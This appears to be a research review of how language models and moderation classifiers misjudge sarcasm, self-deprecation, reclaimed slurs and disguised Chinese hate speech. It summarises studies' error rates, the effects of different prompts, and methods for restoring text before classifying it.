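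GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B received a definition of hate speech and returned a binary label with a short justification. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Harmless, plain: flagged | Harmless, sarcastic: flagged | Hateful, plain: missed | Hateful, sarcastic: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32 of 124 (26%) | 59 of 107 (55%) | 2 of 154 (1%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |
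| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 of 124 (42%) | 64 of 107 (60%) | 3 of 154 (2%) | 23 of 94 (24%) |

False alarms and misses were both more common on sarcastic entries. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, because fewer false alarms would mean more misses. Older classifiers trained on Turkish hate speech mostly erred by missing hate. They caught 66% to 82% of plain hate, depending on the model and training data, but only 29% to 40% of sarcastic hate, often because they didn't detect hostility behind apparent approval.

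The language models' false positives were often sarcastic political comments and criticism. A model might interpret an absurd exaggeration literally, or it might correctly classify a comment as mockery but misidentify the target as an ethnic group instead of a government. Metin and Keküllüoğlu didn't ask the models whether the entries were sarcastic, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

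The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary forum. The researchers looked for discussions where hostility towards Greeks, Jews or refugees was likely, so even the harmless entries concern sensitive subjects. Neither language model is recent. The annotators agreed less about sarcasm than about hate speech, which suggests the sarcastic entries were hard for people too.

### What models take self-deprecating sarcasm for

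Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, tested whether models can tell different kinds of sarcasm apart. Their data consist of 690 lines from television dialogue, each with the lines before it. Annotators sorted the sarcastic lines into seven types:

- **Self-deprecating:** mocking oneself
- **Brooding:** polite words that cover frustration
- **Deadpan:** a flat, emotionless tone
- **Polite:** insincere compliments or courtesy
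- **Obnoxious:** rude remarks aimed at others
- **Raging:** exaggerated anger
- **Manic:** excessive, erratic enthusiasm

The researchers gave five models four kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt listed the types of sarcasm, and the few-shot prompt added an example of each. In the step-by-step prompt, the researchers asked the model to compare the speaker's tone and words with the situation. In the emotion prompt, they asked it to name the emotion the situation called for and the emotion in the line, then look for a mismatch. The table shows the most common wrong answer for self-deprecating sarcasm.

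| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step by step | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not sarcastic | Deadpan | Not sarcastic | Deadpan |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Deadpan | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
| Gemini 2.5 | Deadpan | Deadpan | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Deadpan | Deadpan | Deadpan | Deadpan |
| Qwen 2.5 | Deadpan | Deadpan | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |

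When the models were wrong, their errors depended on the prompt. With the zero-shot prompt, four of the five usually detected sarcasm but chose the wrong type, while with the step-by-step prompt, four usually detected no sarcasm. The instructions may have caused this shift, since the step-by-step prompt told models to assume the speaker was sincere unless there was strong evidence of sarcasm.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 6 of the 23 self-deprecating lines (26%) with the step-by-step prompt and 8 (35%) with the emotion prompt, while people identified 20 (87%). The difference between the prompts is only two lines.

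For a moderator, the most serious error would be mistaking self-deprecating sarcasm for obnoxious sarcasm, which attacks someone else. This was never the most common error in Sarc7, though it may have been the second most common. A model that mistakes self-deprecating sarcasm for deadpan or a sincere remark could still correctly label it non-toxic. Sarc7 didn't test toxicity labeling, so it can't show how often this would happen.

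The type of self-deprecation also matters. Sarc7 includes the example "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!", which is worded as praise. The forum comment "I'm the dumbest player on this server" is worded as an insult and isn't sarcastic. A model could be poor at recognising the first type and have no trouble with the second.

Reading the dialogue as text also removes tone of voice, a useful clue to sarcasm. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, compared text, sound and video in English and Chinese datasets and found that sound alone was more informative than text or video alone. In written posts, people rely on context, punctuation and emoji instead.

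### When step-by-step prompts do worse

Written reasoning did not help older models detect sarcasm in *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), though an operator might expect it to, since the model has to compare the literal meaning with the intended one. The study tested eleven language models on six collections of tweets and forum posts. Its basic prompt asked for only "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic", much like a moderation prompt that asks for a single digit.

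GPT-4 had an average F1 of 68.4 when the prompt included a few labelled examples, but 64.7 when the prompt also guided it through intermediate steps. The drop was larger for the smaller Mistral-7B, from 55.8 to 47.5. Zhang, Zou and colleagues suggest that splitting the task into logical steps doesn't help because people recognise sarcasm intuitively.

On iSarcasmEval, one of the collections, the steps led GPT-4 to find sarcasm in more posts whose writers hadn't intended any, judging by labels the writers themselves supplied. In the published scores, GPT-4 with examples alone caught 90% of the sarcastic posts and wrongly called about 22% of the others sarcastic. With the steps, it caught 87%, and the false-alarm rate rose to about 37%.

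In Sarc7, the step-by-step prompt pushed models the other way, towards "not sarcastic". Compared with the zero-shot prompt, it improved accuracy for all five models but lowered macro-F1 for three. The effect of reasoning on sarcasm detection seems to depend on what the steps prescribe for uncertain cases. Results in Gole and colleagues' forced yes-or-no test were similarly sensitive to the form of the answer.

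Some of the apparent errors reported in SarcasmBench would make no difference to a moderator. GPT-4 failed to recognise sarcasm in a post whose writer admitted to eating a quarter of a pan of brownies, with the hashtags "#damnit" and "#notagain". The researchers call the tone self-deprecating. A moderator should label the post 0 (not toxic) whether it is sarcastic or sincere.

### Insults aimed at oneself

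There is little direct evidence on how often language models flag self-deprecation. The clearest finding concerns detectors that predate the use of language models as moderators. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) reports that these tools failed on sentences in which programmers called themselves or their work "stupid", "dumb" or an "idiot". The tools handled ordinary swearing well, so the difficulty seems to have been identifying the target of the insult.

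In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, a language-model detector flagged 32 of 654 posts that people had labelled non-toxic. Seven of the 32 were jokes, satire, quotations or self-directed remarks. The study counts these together and doesn't report how many of the 654 posts were self-directed remarks, so the false-alarm rate for self-directed remarks is unknown. Another 13 of the false alarms were strong criticism of AI products or companies.

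In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the word "you" made the models more likely to flag a comment. An insult that begins with "I'm" lacks that word, which is some reason to expect fewer false alarms on self-deprecation. But the study didn't test insults aimed at the speaker, and a strong word such as "idiot" could outweigh the absence of "you".

Self-deprecation can also resemble a statement about self-harm. In the third forum comment, "I just blew myself up again" describes a mistake in a game, but a model might take it as a sign of danger. A toxicity label is unsuitable when someone really is at risk, because a 1 could get a plea for help removed and a 0 would leave it unnoticed among the harmless posts. An operator who wants to find such posts needs to ask the model a separate question and handle them differently, such as by sending them to a trained person.

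Operators can test for false alarms on self-deprecation with pairs of comments that differ only in their target, such as "I'm an idiot, I forgot to save" and "You're an idiot, you forgot to save". A model that flags both may be reacting to the word "idiot" or applying a rule that covers insults to any person. Changing the rule to cover only insults to "another person" and rerunning the pairs would help distinguish these causes. If the model then passes the first comment and still flags the second, the rule's original wording probably caused the false alarm.

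## Reclaimed slurs: an audit of eight systems

People sometimes use a slur for their own group to express pride or belonging. When a gay man greets his friends with a slur for gay men, he isn't attacking anyone, but a stranger could shout the same word as abuse. The right verdict often depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal, whereas self-deprecating text usually shows that the speaker is also the target.

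### Three hundred posts and their annotators

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (short for "if you know, you know"), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked people from the targeted groups to judge posts that contain slurs. Their dataset has 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word for Black people, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. About half came from Twitter. Most of the others came from DynaHate, a collection of examples deliberately made difficult for hate speech classifiers, so the dataset isn't a sample of everyday use. Six annotators judged the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

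The annotators first assumed that the author of the post belonged to the group the slur targets, and labeled the use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. In pride reclamation, the slur becomes a proud and acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, it expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a general name. The annotators separately judged whether the use was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author. They also said whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not.

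The percentages in the table are shares of all answers given, calculated from the published counts.

| Answer | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed (pride or insular) | 73% | 49% | 36% |
| Derogatory | 46% | 57% | 68% |
| Report it, if the author is a member | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Agreement on "reclaimed" or "neither" (alpha) | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

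The last row gives Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two annotators and for blank answers. Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.8. People from the same community agreed barely more often than chance would produce, and for the n-word they agreed no more often than chance. Their highest alpha on any question was 0.33, on whether a b-word post was derogatory.

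Some disagreements came from missing context. Two annotators read a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because one connected it with Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Others came from personal history. One trans interviewee didn't think the f-slur was theirs to reclaim, because they associated it with gay men who aren't trans.

The annotators also sorted each post into one of eight contexts: counter speech (a reply to an attack), quotation, discussion of the slur itself, discussion of identity within the group, sexualisation, sarcasm, recollection of a time when someone used the word, and neologism (turning the slur into a new word or a different part of speech). Like the eight intents in Mouse, these contexts don't determine whether a post is acceptable. A sarcastic post can be affectionate or cruel, so an operator who puts this list in a prompt still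 has to say which uses to allow. The annotators also found the contexts hard to tell apart, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.22 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

### Turning different outputs into one label

With Perspective API about to close, Chance and Chang used IYKYK to test eight possible replacements. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small Llama-based model labeled WildChat in the study. The other four were moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Perspective was the baseline.

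The general-purpose models could answer the study's question directly by labelling the slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Most of the moderation systems have a fixed kind of output, which Chance and Chang had to translate into an answer.

| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose models | A label, one of the eight contexts and an explanation | The label "derogatory" |
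| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Scores for hate, harassment and other categories, plus a label | The label "derogatory" |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | "Safe", or "unsafe" with codes for 14 kinds of hazard | "Unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | A probability above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal | A harmful request |
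| Perspective API | A score for attacks on identity | A score of at least 0.7 |

Omni-Moderation is a scoring service, but Chance and Chang also report written explanations from it, produced through an "integrated configuration" that they don't describe. If a generative model wrote those explanations, the results for Omni-Moderation partly reflect that model.

Treating "unsafe" as equivalent to "derogatory" causes a larger problem, because they are different judgements. A post in which someone proudly calls herself by a slur and then threatens her landlord is unsafe, even though the slur is reclaimed. When someone describes being called the f-word in the street, the slur is not reclaimed, but few moderators would want to remove the post. Llama Guard 3 could classify both posts correctly under its own policy and still be marked wrong on both.

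The reference labels have a similar flaw. Chance and Chang treat "neither" as "derogatory", although IYKYK asked about the two separately. For the n-word, annotators gave 161 answers of "neither" and 276 of "derogatory", so at least 115 answers described a use that was both reclaimed and derogatory, as when one member of a group insults another with a slur the group has reclaimed. A model that labelled such a post derogatory would be marked wrong, even if the annotators had also called it derogatory.

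The annotators' answers about reporting would have been a fairer standard for the guard models, since those answers concern what a moderation system should do. The researchers could have compared each system's flags with the answers for a member and for an outsider.

The audit also used most of the moderation systems outside their intended purpose. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced the first Llama Guard, treats moderating human posts as a separate task, because people write differently from chatbots and because a chatbot's reply comes paired with a request. WildGuard checks for harmful requests, but a social media post usually isn't a request. Chance and Chang acknowledge this but say that platforms increasingly reuse such systems for posts.

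### Agreement close to chance

Kappa between the systems' labels and the annotators' majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the n-word, every system except Llama 3 had a negative kappa, and Llama 3 reached only 0.04.

Roughly 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of about 0.59. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

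The n-word results are hard to interpret because the annotators' own agreement on that label was about zero. The majority vote is therefore a weak standard, though it can be steadier than the individual votes behind it. With 100 posts per slur, chance could also produce a kappa slightly below zero. The data support the conclusion that none of these systems reproduced the community's majority label, but not that the models systematically reversed it.

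WildGuard failed more clearly. It flagged every reclaimed post, so its F1, calculated here with "reclaimed" as the positive class, was zero. Its accuracy was 0.37, slightly lower than if it had flagged everything, since about 41% of the posts were derogatory. The difference implies that it passed about a dozen posts, all of them derogatory. It would still do badly against a different reference label, because it flagged about 96% of the posts, while the annotators wanted to report no more than 56% for any slur, even when they imagined an outsider as the author.

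Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always under its hate category. That category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race, which a proud use by a member of the group doesn't do, so these flags didn't follow the model's own policy. Omni-Moderation gave high hate or harassment scores to many reclaimed posts, and hate scores near zero to many derogatory posts with the b-word.

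Chance and Chang found that neither general-purpose nor specialised models consistently did better. They had expected the general-purpose models to do better, on the theory that specialised training makes a model less sensitive to context. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were nearly level. An operator therefore can't choose a system for this task by whether it is general-purpose or specialised.

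### Adding definitions to the prompt

In a second run, Chance and Chang gave the models a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and explained each of the eight contexts. F1 against the annotators' labels rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma. It fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were more often wrong than right.

The longer prompt also cast the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant, and told it to assume that the author belonged to the group. The IYKYK annotators had made the same assumption when they chose their labels, but the short prompt didn't mention it, so the models in the first run had a slightly different task from the annotators. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. A run that added only the instruction would show how much.

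The definitions seem to have changed the models' wording more than their reasoning. Terms from the definition of "reclaimed" appeared in the models' explanations for both labels. The word "reclamatory", which was only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. In the first run, the models had more often cited features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags.

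Definitions also had mixed effects on how well the models identified the contexts. Both prompts named the eight contexts, but only the longer one defined them. The table shows the share of posts for which each model chose the annotators' context. Random guessing would score about 13%.

| Model | Names only | Names and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
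| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

When given the definitions, WildChat labelled every post as counter speech, quotation or sexualisation. Gemma 2 improved overall, but its accuracy on the b-word fell from 41% to 23%.

Naming the context probably had little effect on the label, because the short prompt's answer format put the label first, then the context, then the explanation. To test whether an intent taxonomy helps, an operator would need to ask for the context before the label and state which contexts the rule allows.

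Definitions have had similarly uneven effects on the detection of hate speech in general. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, built definitions from interchangeable parts and tested them on three small models and three datasets. Every definition improved Flan-T5's macro-F1, by up to about four points. Llama 3 scored 84.8 on the HateCheck test without a definition and between 76 and 80 with one, partly because it flagged more harmless posts when given a definition. Mistral improved most when the definition specified that hate can be implicit.

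The content of an added sentence also mattered. A sentence on what doesn't count as hate speech cut Mistral's error rate from 35% to 23% on harmless statements that resemble hate. Even Llama 3, the best of the three models on HateCheck, misjudged 94% of the statements that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. IYKYK's taxonomy would class these as counter speech.

Chance and Chang conclude that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can't be steered, because their outputs don't vary with the prompt. That conclusion may be too strong for Llama Guard 3. *Llama Guard* describes adapting the original model to new categories by putting them in the prompt. The audit didn't test adding an exemption for reclaimed slurs to Llama Guard 3's hate category, which an operator could try.

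### How ShieldGemma improved without telling posts apart

The researchers changed ShieldGemma's policy instead of the task. Its hate speech policy mentions racial slurs, and they added a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

The scores fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the higher F1 may not reflect better judgement. Ten invented posts, six reclaimed and four derogatory, show how a general fall in scores can raise F1. The new sentence lowers every score by exactly 0.10, and a score above 0.5 counts as "derogatory".

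| Posts | Original scores | Scores with the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Six reclaimed | 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Four derogatory | 0.80, 0.65, 0.56, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.46, 0.30 |

Before the change, the model correctly passes two of the six reclaimed posts and wrongly passes one derogatory post. With "reclaimed" as the positive class, F1 is (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 1 + 4) = 0.44. After the change, it correctly passes four reclaimed posts and wrongly passes two derogatory ones, so F1 is (2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 2 + 2) = 0.67. The model still ranks the posts in the same order, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 under the original policy would have produced the same ten labels.

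The gain depends on how common reclaimed posts are. Suppose there were 24 derogatory posts instead of four, with the same spread of scores. Adding the new sentence would then raise F1 only from 0.29 to 0.36 and lower accuracy from 67% to 53%, because it would let through six more derogatory posts but only two more reclaimed ones.

In the real data, the results for the n-word fit this explanation best. The average score fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, so the sentence barely separated them, yet F1 rose by 0.29. On the b-word, scores fell further for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. The overall averages are consistent with a small selective effect, perhaps on the f-word. The audit doesn't report the area under the ROC curve, which would settle the question because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

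Even the improved F1 of 0.64 is lower than the 0.74 that a program would get by answering "reclaimed" every time.

### What the text leaves out

A model that receives only the text has to give it the same label whoever wrote it. For the n-word, annotators favoured reporting in 24% of their answers when they imagined the author as a member of the targeted group, and in 54% when they imagined an outsider. At least 30% of these judgements therefore depend on the author, and in each such case either label is wrong for one of the two authors. The gap is almost as large for the f-word and about half as large for the b-word.

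Perspective's scores were closer to annotators' judgments for an imagined outsider than for an imagined member. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 for an outsider and 0.42 for a member. None of these posts scored below 0.40. The comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are well calibrated, which is doubtful, but the difference between the two gaps is too large to ignore.

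*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling language models who is speaking helps them judge posts containing slurs against LGBTQ people. The researchers turned real posts by non-binary Twitter users into 109 templates, inserted different slurs, and had transgender and non-binary annotators judge the results. The models did worst on posts that themselves suggested the author belonged to the targeted group, with an F1 of 0.24 or less. They still flagged harmless posts when the prompt stated the author's identity, and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

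On a real platform, the operator would also have to find that information. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms. For Italian and Spanish, teams could use the author's biography as well as the post. Adding the biography lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons and never raised macro-F1 by more than about 0.03. Many biographies contained only remarks such as "Music lover". Most entries were small models trained on labelled posts, so a large model might make better use of a biography.

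*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to guess, from each post and its author's biography, whether the author had ties to the LGBTQ community, then trained a second model on those guesses. Adding that model gave a macro-F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 without it. The differences were within the range of chance, so the guesses added nothing measurable to what the simpler model could learn from the same text.

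Guessing authors' identities also carries risks for users. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and Chance and colleagues oppose the practice because it would support surveillance. What users write in their profiles can also get them punished. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans".

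Chance and Chang suggest leaving such posts to human review and involving the communities in writing the policy. A reviewer can read the thread and see how others responded, which a model given only the post can't do. But the low agreement in IYKYK means the outcome would still depend on which reviewer got the case, even if every reviewer came from the right community.

The competition also shows why an operator shouldn't copy the settings that work best on IYKYK. Reclaimed uses made up 19% of the Italian posts, 15% of the Spanish and 9% of the English, compared with 59% in IYKYK. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because many of the competition's other posts used words such as "trans" neutrally. Still, a rule that passes more posts of every kind will score better on IYKYK than on a forum where most slurs are attacks.

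### The age of the systems

The audit appeared in 2026, but the systems it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a recent reasoning model trained to apply a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard models remain relevant because people still use them. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) described OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as state of the art.

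There is little evidence on newer models. The best English entry in the competition combined Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms and reached a macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a small trained classifier. Ferrando and colleagues found scores of around 0.9 in Italian, but there the spelling often indicated whether a slur was reclaimed. For example, one altered form of a common slur appeared only in reclaimed posts.

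Newer models may well recognise more quotations, song lyrics and in-jokes. Perspective gave a high toxicity score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, because a British word for a cigarette is also a slur. A model with wider knowledge should get that right. But if a post would be acceptable only from a member of the group, the model can't tell from the wording alone whether a member wrote it.

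## Coded hate speech: does deciphering first help?

In May 2025, two posts on Meta's platforms used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. One was a Facebook video from Brazil that showed a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and used a monkey emoji as the entire caption. The other was a comment in Ireland on an Instagram video about teenagers who shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter used the emoji to stand for Black people and looked forward to "glorious fun" with them in the street.

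Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations but removed neither. The classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless and couldn't confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritise either for human review. When users appealed, reviewers left both posts up. A routing error had also assigned the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

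The users then appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board had taken up the cases. The Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) found that both posts broke Meta's rule against dehumanising comparisons with animals. Meta's guidance for reviewers already listed the monkey emoji as a possible comparison of this kind, so the reviewers' mistake wasn't due to a gap in the rule.

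The Board told Meta to audit the training data for its automated systems and keep updating it with new hateful uses of emoji in all languages. It also asked Meta to coordinate its measures against hateful campaigns and to monitor emoji abuse around major sporting events. No language model had reviewed either post. Meta now uses language models for second opinions, mainly on content already flagged for removal. This would not have helped here, because the classifier let both posts through.

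A deciphering step might not have helped either. It would turn the emoji into the word "monkey", but the model would still have to work out who was being called a monkey. In the Irish case, that information was in the video above the comment. In the Brazilian case, working it out depended on knowing that football fans had racially abused Brazilian players with the same comparison.

### What a moderator needs to know

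Some writers alter the spelling or sound of a hostile word. A moderator who knows the language, its sounds and its current slang can still recover the word from the text.

Others use a dog whistle, an ordinary phrase that has a second meaning for insiders. Suppose one clan on the game forum starts calling players from a certain country "early birds". The comment "Too many early birds on this server tonight" contains no disguised word to restore, so a model can't decipher it without information about the clan's usage. A moderator needs to know the usage and have some reason to think the writer shares it.

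A polite argument can also be hostile, even when every word has its usual meaning. The writer states a value and makes a claim, then leaves readers to conclude that a group should be kept out. A moderator has to recognize that conclusion and decide whether the rule forbids implying it.

### Disguised words in Chinese

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much disguise alone affects a model's verdict. They took 4,582 Chinese sentences about race, gender, region and LGBTQ people, half of them offensive. Where possible, they chose harmless sentences that contained the same swear words as the offensive ones. Software then replaced about 30% of the characters in each sentence with either similar-sounding characters or emoji.

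GPT-4o classified the sentences without further training, while the three smaller models were first trained on another set of labelled Chinese posts. All four answered with a 0 or a 1. The table gives macro-F1 scores for a short Chinese prompt.

| Model | Original text | Sound-alike characters | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
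| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |

Every score fell, though the smaller models' scores were already low. The language of the prompt affected scores as much as disguising the text did. With English instructions, GPT-4o scored only 0.621 on the emoji sentences.

GPT-4o sometimes labelled a sentence correctly without understanding it. It correctly flagged one emoji sentence that said sarcastically that women who go near a certain type of man will be unhappy. But it missed the emoji that meant "not", which reversed the meaning, and flagged the sentence for suggesting that women need men to be happy. Lin and colleagues' results on Mouse, where many correct verdicts came with failed translations, suggest that this is common.

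A program that picks replacements from a dictionary is more predictable than a person. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, for *Lost in Pronunciation*. Each comment contains a sound-based replacement written in other Chinese characters, Latin letters, numerals or a mixture. Half of the comments are offensive and the rest are puns and typing errors, so a model can't do well by treating every replacement as abuse.

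The models mostly erred by missing offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged only 6 harmless ones. The reasoning model o3-mini had the highest F1, 0.672, and caught 54% of the offensive comments. On Mouse, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 38% of harmless sentences. The two tests used different models, texts and prompts. Guo and colleagues mentioned in their prompt that a comment might contain homophones, but they didn't list abusive examples, which the Mouse prompt does.

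Comments that replaced one Chinese character with another were the hardest. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.57 on these and 0.89 on comments that used Latin letters. A sentence made entirely of ordinary characters can have a plausible literal meaning, so a model may miss the coded one. Latin letters stand out in Chinese text, and some of the abbreviations are well known.

### Reasoning is not the same as restoring

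Guo and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before giving the digit. In a separate test, they added pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, to the comment. The rates below are calculated from their published error counts.

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Digit only | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning first | 37.2% | 2.4% |
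| GPT-4o | Digit only, pinyin added | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Digit only | 52.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning first | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Digit only, pinyin added | 58.0% | 15.6% |

Reasoning lowered recall for all five models that Guo and colleagues tested this way. In one published example, an insult reads literally as a harmless remark about a building. GPT-4o wrote that it found no offensive content formed by homophones, then reasoned from the literal meaning to a label of 0. The prompt included a warning that homophones might be present, but no instruction to write out what the sentence might sound like.

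Pinyin does part of the deciphering for the model. Software converts each character to its sound, without the tone, so a word and its exact sound-alike become the same string of letters. That string is ambiguous, because many innocent words share it too. Recall rose by about six points for both models, with two or three extra false alarms. Both models still missed at least 42% of the offensive comments, in part because many replacements only approximate the original sound.

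In Xiao and colleagues' earlier work, adding pinyin had mixed effects on the models' scores, although they reported that it made every model worse. On sentences with sound-alike characters, pinyin raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.727 to 0.741 with the Chinese prompt and from 0.709 to 0.719 with the English one. It lowered the three smaller models' scores by about two or three points with the Chinese prompt and hardly changed them with the English one. It also lowered GPT-4o's score on undisguised text, from 0.796 to 0.763, which is a reason to add pinyin only where a disguise seems likely.

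None of these prompts told the model to restore the sentence before judging it. The most direct test of that instruction comes from scam detection. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, sorted 1,000 real Chinese text messages into fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was 62.8% accurate when it had to give only the category. Accuracy reached 81.5% with a three-stage method in which the same base model identified disguises, restored the text and then classified it.

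We can't attribute that gain to restoration alone, because the three-stage method also let the model write out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they trained the model for the task. Their trained systems offer a cleaner comparison. The false-alarm rates in the table come from single runs on 250 harmless messages.

| Method | Accuracy | Risky messages caught | False-alarm rate | Average delay |
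|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on labels alone | 75.8% | 79.2% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
| A second model restores the text first | 83.4% | 86.2% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| One model trained to restore, then to give only a label | 86.6% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |

The first two rows use the same classifier, so the improvement comes from the restored text. Misses and false alarms both fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Restoring the text roughly doubled the delay.

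The last row is closer to the silent steps in the Mouse prompt. Huang and colleagues first trained a model to mark each disguised passage, name the kind of disguise, restore the sentence and label it. They then trained it mainly to output the label alone. Without writing out a restored sentence, the finished model did better than the two-model system, and when asked, it could still identify every disguised passage in 89% of a sample of risky messages. A model can therefore learn to use deciphering without showing it, but this one needed 30,000 training examples, and telling a model without that training to decipher "internally" is a much weaker intervention.

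A larger model may not need a separate deciphering step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which helped create the training data, reached 92.2% when prompted directly for the category.

Restoration may work less well for hate speech than these results suggest. In the scam data, only risky messages contain deliberate disguises, so a disguise is itself a warning sign, which it would not be in a community that writes in puns. Restoring a word such as "winnings" also makes a gambling advert much easier to identify, whereas a restored insult may still be a joke, a quotation or a remark about oneself.

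### When the restored text is wrong

A deciphering step can also introduce errors. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models restore the original characters, without asking for a toxicity verdict. An answer counted as correct only if it restored every disguised character and changed nothing else, including in sentences with no disguise. On the ToxiCloakCN sentences with sound-alike characters, a prompted GPT-4o got 25% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 41%.

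Ma and colleagues' own method handled 81% correctly. It works in three steps:

1. **Find candidates.** A program compares every short stretch of the sentence with a list of known toxic words, and marks any stretch that sounds the same or nearly the same.
2. **Test each candidate.** A language model computes how probable the whole sentence is before and after the replacement. The score is log P(original) − log P(replaced), and a negative score favours the replacement.
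3. **Replace and repeat.** The program makes the replacement with the most negative score, then rescores the rest, because each restored word changes the context for the others.

If the original sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the version with the replacement has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the score is −4.6 (in natural logarithms), so the program makes the replacement.

The second step, testing the candidates, is essential because without it only about 10% of the characters the program changed were restored correctly. For example, an everyday word for "clean" matched a similar-sounding insult. Testing raised the share of correct changes to 90%, although the share of disguised characters restored fell from 78% to 64%. A moderation system that skipped the test would insert insults into innocent comments and then flag those comments.

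The comparison with GPT-4o favours the specialised method, whose word list came from the same source as the words that the software had disguised. The answer was therefore nearly always on the list. GPT-4o had no list, only a short instruction to correct disguised characters. On a real forum, the method would miss any term not yet on its list.

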